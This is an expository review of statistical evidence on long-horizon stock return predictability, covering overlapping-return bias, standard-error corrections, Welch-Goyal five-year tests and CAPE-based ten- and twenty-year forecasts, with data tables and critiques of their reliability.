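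Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2008) show in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* that significant results at one, two, three, four and five years are close to being one result reported five times. If returns are unpredictable and the predictor is as persistent as the dividend yield, the correlation between the estimated one-year and two-year slopes is 99%, and between the one-year and five-year slopes it is 94%.

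Regressions over several years use one unusual return many times. Suppose the market soars in 1954 while the dividend yield happens to be high. The one-year regression pairs that return with a single value of the yield. The five-year regression includes it in five overlapping returns, which are paired with five nearly identical values of the yield. A coincidence that raises the one-year slope therefore raises the five-year slope almost five times as much.

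In the working-paper version, Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005) simulated 100,000 samples, each with 75 years of returns that no variable could predict and a predictor that behaved like the dividend yield. In 66% of the samples, the slopes rose or fell steadily as the forecast horizon lengthened from one year to five. The table compares the average pattern with US data for 1926 to 2004, leaving out simulated samples in which the one-year slope or R² was almost zero. Each entry is a multiple of the one-year figure.

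| Horizon | Slope, actual | Slope, simulated | R², actual | R², simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.96 |
| 3 years | 2.98 | 2.80 | 3.07 | 2.88 |
| 4 years | 3.53 | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.77 |
| 5 years | 3.99 | 4.32 | 4.02 | 4.61 |

The actual R² rose from 5.16% at one year to 20.76% at five, about as much as expected if the one-year result were due to chance. Boudoukh and colleagues also derive the expected growth in R² for a useless predictor whose one-year slope is positive by chance, and the formula is the same as for a genuine predictor. A researcher therefore cannot use a rising R² to tell whether a predictor is genuine.

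Boudoukh and colleagues then test all five horizons together, allowing for the correlations among the slopes. With simulated critical values, none of the standard predictors, including the dividend yield, the book-to-market ratio and the term spread, is significant at the 10% level. Two other variables are clearly significant: percent equity issuing, and a payout yield that counts dividends and buybacks minus new shares. The joint test cannot rule out that the standard predictors have some weak predictive ability. The researchers accept that it has little power against a persistent variable with a constant monthly slope, because such a variable produces the same pattern as chance. They still describe the match between the actual and simulated patterns as evidence that the annual results are sampling error, which is a stronger conclusion than their argument supports.

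### Standard errors for overlapping returns

An ordinary standard error treats the overlapping observations as independent and is far too small. Researchers have three common corrections.

Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick's 1980 method adds the covariances up to h − 1 periods apart at full weight, as the Diebold-Mariano test does. The estimates of these covariances are poor when there are few separate periods.

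Whitney Newey and Kenneth West's 1987 method gives smaller weights to covariances at longer lags. This prevents negative variance estimates but leaves out some of the correlation that overlapping returns create. Suppose a regression on annual data forecasts five-year returns using a predictor that is as persistent as the dividend yield but has no predictive power. With four lags and the usual weights, the standard error is about 17% too small, even if every covariance is estimated perfectly, so the t-statistic is about 20% too large.

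In 1992, Hodrick suggested a way around the problem of overlapping returns. The slope of a long-horizon regression depends on the predictor x(t) times the sum of the next h returns, added up over the sample. Multiplying each single-period return by the sum of the previous h values of x gives the same total, apart from a few terms at the ends of the sample. Single-period returns don't overlap, so if returns are unpredictable, there are no covariances between periods to estimate. The method assumes that the predictor is useless, so it suits tests of that hypothesis.

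Hodrick's regrouping also explains why long horizons add so little information. A five-year regression is almost the same as a one-month regression on the predictor's average over the past five years. If the predictor hardly changes, that average is close to the predictor's current value.

Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson report that the adjustments researchers have used for overlapping observations produced greatly overstated t-statistics. They conclude that long-horizon predictability has much less statistical evidence behind it than published research implies.

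### The case for long horizons

Long-horizon regressions shaped how economists think about the stock market. In a 1997 textbook quoted by Boudoukh and colleagues, John Campbell, Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay call the monthly results unimpressive, with R²s never above 2%, and contrast them with R²s of 14% at two years and 26% at four. In 1999, Cochrane listed predictability over the business cycle and longer horizons among the main new facts in finance.

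The criticism of overlapping returns is compatible with this view. It shows that long-horizon results repeat short-horizon ones, so if the short-horizon relationship is real, the high R² at five years is real too. An R² of 10% or 20% matters to people who plan over decades, such as those deciding how much to save for retirement. Cochrane's evidence that dividend growth does not explain movements in the dividend-price ratio also supports a real relationship, and it doesn't depend on counting horizons as separate tests.

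A direct regression on long-horizon returns can also detect predictability that a one-month regression misses if the predictor affects returns only after a delay, or if its monthly values are noisy but its long-run average is informative.

There is also some evidence that good and bad decades partly offset each other. Annual returns since 1872 have a standard deviation of 18.25%, according to *Estimating Long-Term Expected Returns* (Ma, Marshall and colleagues, 2024). If each year's return were independent of the others, the standard deviation of average annual returns would be about 5.8% over ten years and 4.1% over twenty. The actual figures are 4.5% and 2.9%. If long-run returns really do vary less than independence implies, forecasts face less noise and their R² can rise faster than the formula suggests. But the data contain only seven separate 20-year periods, and measuring variation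 around the sample's own average understates it.

### Five-year forecasts

Welch and Goyal repeated their annual tests with overlapping five-year equity premiums. They describe these results as preliminary because there are few separate five-year periods. Published critical values do not cover overlapping returns, so Welch and Goyal simulated their own. The table shows adjusted R²s, first for forecasts starting 20 years into each series and then for those starting in 1965.

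| Predictor | In-sample | Out-of-sample | From 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment to capital | 33.99% | 12.99% | 12.99% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 10.24% | −1.19% | −26.09% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 6.24% | −1.04% | −3.03% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 10.78% | −13.06% | −46.34% |
| Term spread | 7.84% | −26.52% | 10.46% |
| Default spread | 3.54% | −59.33% | 4.97% |
| Kitchen sink | 41.48% | −499.83% | −442.08% |

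The in-sample fits are much higher than the annual ones, as the growth formula predicts, but most of the out-of-sample scores are still negative. The kitchen-sink regression shows the problem with long horizons most clearly. With twenty years of data, it has to estimate more than a dozen coefficients from at most 16 completed five-year returns, all overlapping. Over five-year periods, its typical error was 45 percentage points larger than the historical mean's.

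Only two predictors did well over the full test. One was cay, the variable built from consumption, wealth and income, which scored 9.10% when Welch and Goyal used only coefficients available at the time. The other was the investment-capital ratio, which owes its success to the stock-market crash of 2000. Its forecasts from those years were:

| Forecast made in | Period | Actual premium | Historical mean | Investment to capital |
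|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1996–2000 | 58% | 30% | 22% |
| 1996 | 1997–2001 | 27% | 31% | 9% |
| 1997 | 1998–2002 | −23% | 31% | −1% |
| 1998 | 1999–2003 | −19% | 33% | −9% |
| 1999 | 2000–2004 | −25% | 34% | −7% |
| 2000 | 2001–2005 | −8% | 34% | −6% |

The investment-capital ratio's forecasts turned negative in 1997, when the historical mean still forecast a gain of about 30%. That was a success, but the last four forecasts all cover 2001 and 2002, so they are closer to one correct call than to four. Those four forecasts account for roughly all of the reduction in squared error implied by the published RMSE difference and R² for the full test. Without them, the ratio would have about tied with the historical mean.

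Welch and Goyal called both the investment-capital ratio and cay promising but hesitated to endorse them. Using data to 2020, Welch and colleagues later found that the investment-capital ratio still beats the historical mean in quarterly forecasts, but cay does much worse.

Whether the term spread and the default spread beat the historical mean depends on the starting date. Both did very badly in the longer test but beat the mean when forecasts began in 1965. In a test of five-year returns, changing the start date adds or removes only a few separate five-year periods, and any one of them can change the result.

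In the simulations, predictors are also harder to detect at long horizons, contrary to the idea that long horizons make detection easier. A stable investment-capital ratio would pass Welch and Goyal's annual test 47% of the time but their five-year test only 22%. For net equity expansion, the chance falls from 57% to 21%.

### Ten and twenty years

The most favourable evidence comes from valuation ratios at still longer horizons. Ma and colleagues tested 15 ways of forecasting the average annual return on the S&P 500 over the next ten and twenty years. Two of them use CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, the inverse of the smoothed earnings-price ratio. Their version of CAPE also assumes that dividends are reinvested.

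Their preferred model adds three components:

1. The current dividend yield.
2. The average growth rate of dividends to date.
3. A forecast of the change in valuation, from a regression of the rest of the return on CAPE.

The first two components are the Gordon growth model, so the data determine only the coefficients in the third. The table compares out-of-sample R²s against the historical mean:

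| Model | Ten years, 1891–2020 | Ten years, 1988–2020 | Twenty years, 1891–2020 | Twenty years, 1988–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield, regression | −11.5% | −4.2% | 12.0% | 57.0% |
| Dividend yield plus growth | 2.6% | −5.0% | −14.9% | −26.1% |
| CAPE, regression | 20.4% | −9.7% | 31.6% | −76.7% |
| Three components | 30.5% | 24.2% | 37.2% | 57.1% |

The three-component model did best overall and beat the mean in every column, although a few of the other 14 models scored higher in some periods. Predictability was much weaker at five years than at ten, with an average R² across the models of 1.54% compared with 9.16%.

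These R²s are too imprecise to settle the matter. Consecutive ten-year outcomes share nine years, so a model that was lucky in one forecast was probably lucky in the next as well. If a forecast is no more accurate than the mean, its measured R² has a standard error of roughly

2 × √(q/n)

where n is the number of separate periods and q is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, divided by the variance of returns. With 13 separate decades and a q of 30%, the standard error is about 30 percentage points. The 30.5% is therefore only about one standard error above zero. The evidence that CAPE contains some information is stronger, because a useless predictor whose forecasts varied this much would be expected to score about −30%.

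The recent columns contain even less evidence, because the years from 1988 to 2020 include only three separate decades and one separate 20-year period. With so few separate periods, the regression on CAPE can score −76.7% in the same column where the three-component model scores 57.1%.

Ma and colleagues argue that overlap does not affect out-of-sample measures such as the mean squared error. The average error does still describe past accuracy correctly, but overlap makes it a much less reliable guide to future accuracy. Ma and colleagues allow for overlap when they test differences in absolute error, by resampling blocks of neighbouring forecasts. On that test, the preferred model's advantage at ten years ahead is significant at the 5% level for the full period and for 1955 to 2020, but not for 1988 to 2020.

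They also simulated returns that were unrelated to the predictors. In 95% of these simulations, the three-component model's 20-year R² stayed below about 3%, compared with 37.2% in the actual data. They matched the simulated predictors to the averages, volatilities and correlations of the real ones, but don't mention adjusting for persistence. Persistence makes chance patterns grow with the horizon, so a simulation without it would make the actual result look more exceptional than it is.

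In another of their simulations, they assumed that the dividend yield does predict returns, and its ten-year score of −11.5% was still within the normal range. A real predictor can therefore easily lose to the mean at this horizon, even over more than a century.

They write that each regression uses "data up to time t", but do not say explicitly whether this excludes outcomes that were still incomplete at that time. The reported errors suggest that they did exclude them, since the 20-year regressions seem to start later than the forecasts that need no regression.

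A trading test avoids some of the overlap, because a portfolio earns a new return each year. Ma and colleagues divided money between stocks and bonds once a year, using the ten-year forecasts. From 1891 to 2020, the portfolio based on the preferred model had a Sharpe ratio 61% higher than the one based on the historical mean. This is supporting evidence, but choosing the best of 15 models after seeing the results biases the comparison in that model's favor.

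### New versions of CAPE

CAPE has signalled low returns for most of the time since the early 1990s, but stocks have often done well. In *CAPE Ratios and Long-Term Returns* (2026), Ma and the same co-authors try to fix the ratio. They point out that the usual CAPE compares the prices of the companies in the index today with the past earnings of the companies that were in it then. They instead compute a ratio for each current member from its own earnings history and weight the ratios by the companies' market values.

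According to LeCompte's (2026) summary, *CAPE Ratio (P/E10) Based on Index Component CAPEs*, this change raises the out-of-sample R² for ten-year returns to 57%, from 47% with the usual CAPE. The predictions run from 1974 to 2024, or about five separate decades. If the variance of the forecasts is half that of returns, the standard error is about 63 percentage points, so neither figure is reliable evidence that the forecasts are more accurate than the mean. The 47% for the usual CAPE is also much higher than most of the CAPE regression's ten-year scores in the 2024 article, so the choice of regression method and period may matter more than the new way of measuring earnings.

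Dino Palazzo of the Federal Reserve Board proposes a different correction in a paper that appears in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026). He blames accounting rules for the false warnings. Companies must deduct research spending from earnings immediately, and they now report large, irregular write-downs. Both lower measured earnings and raise CAPE. Removing these effects restores the ratio's ability to predict returns. The explanation is plausible, but Palazzo made the correction after the forecasts had failed, so only later returns can test it fairly.

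Estrada (2026) finds that dividend yields, price-earnings ratios and CAPE produce better ten-year forecasts when they are unusually high or low than when they are near the middle of their range. A stable regression would behave this way, because its forecast equals the historical mean when the predictor is at its average and can differ noticeably from it only when the predictor is far from average. But extreme valuations come in a few long episodes, so restricting the test to them leaves even fewer separate outcomes.

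Forecasters who agree that CAPE matters can still disagree widely about returns over the next decade. Xu (2025), in *Using Cape to Estimate Future Stock Returns*, notes that the forecast can change a great deal depending on how CAPE enters the regression and which other variables are included. Xu cites Wall Street forecasts of real stock returns as low as 1% a year for the coming decade, after a decade in which stocks returned 10.5% a year. CAPE was also above its long-run average at the start of that earlier decade.
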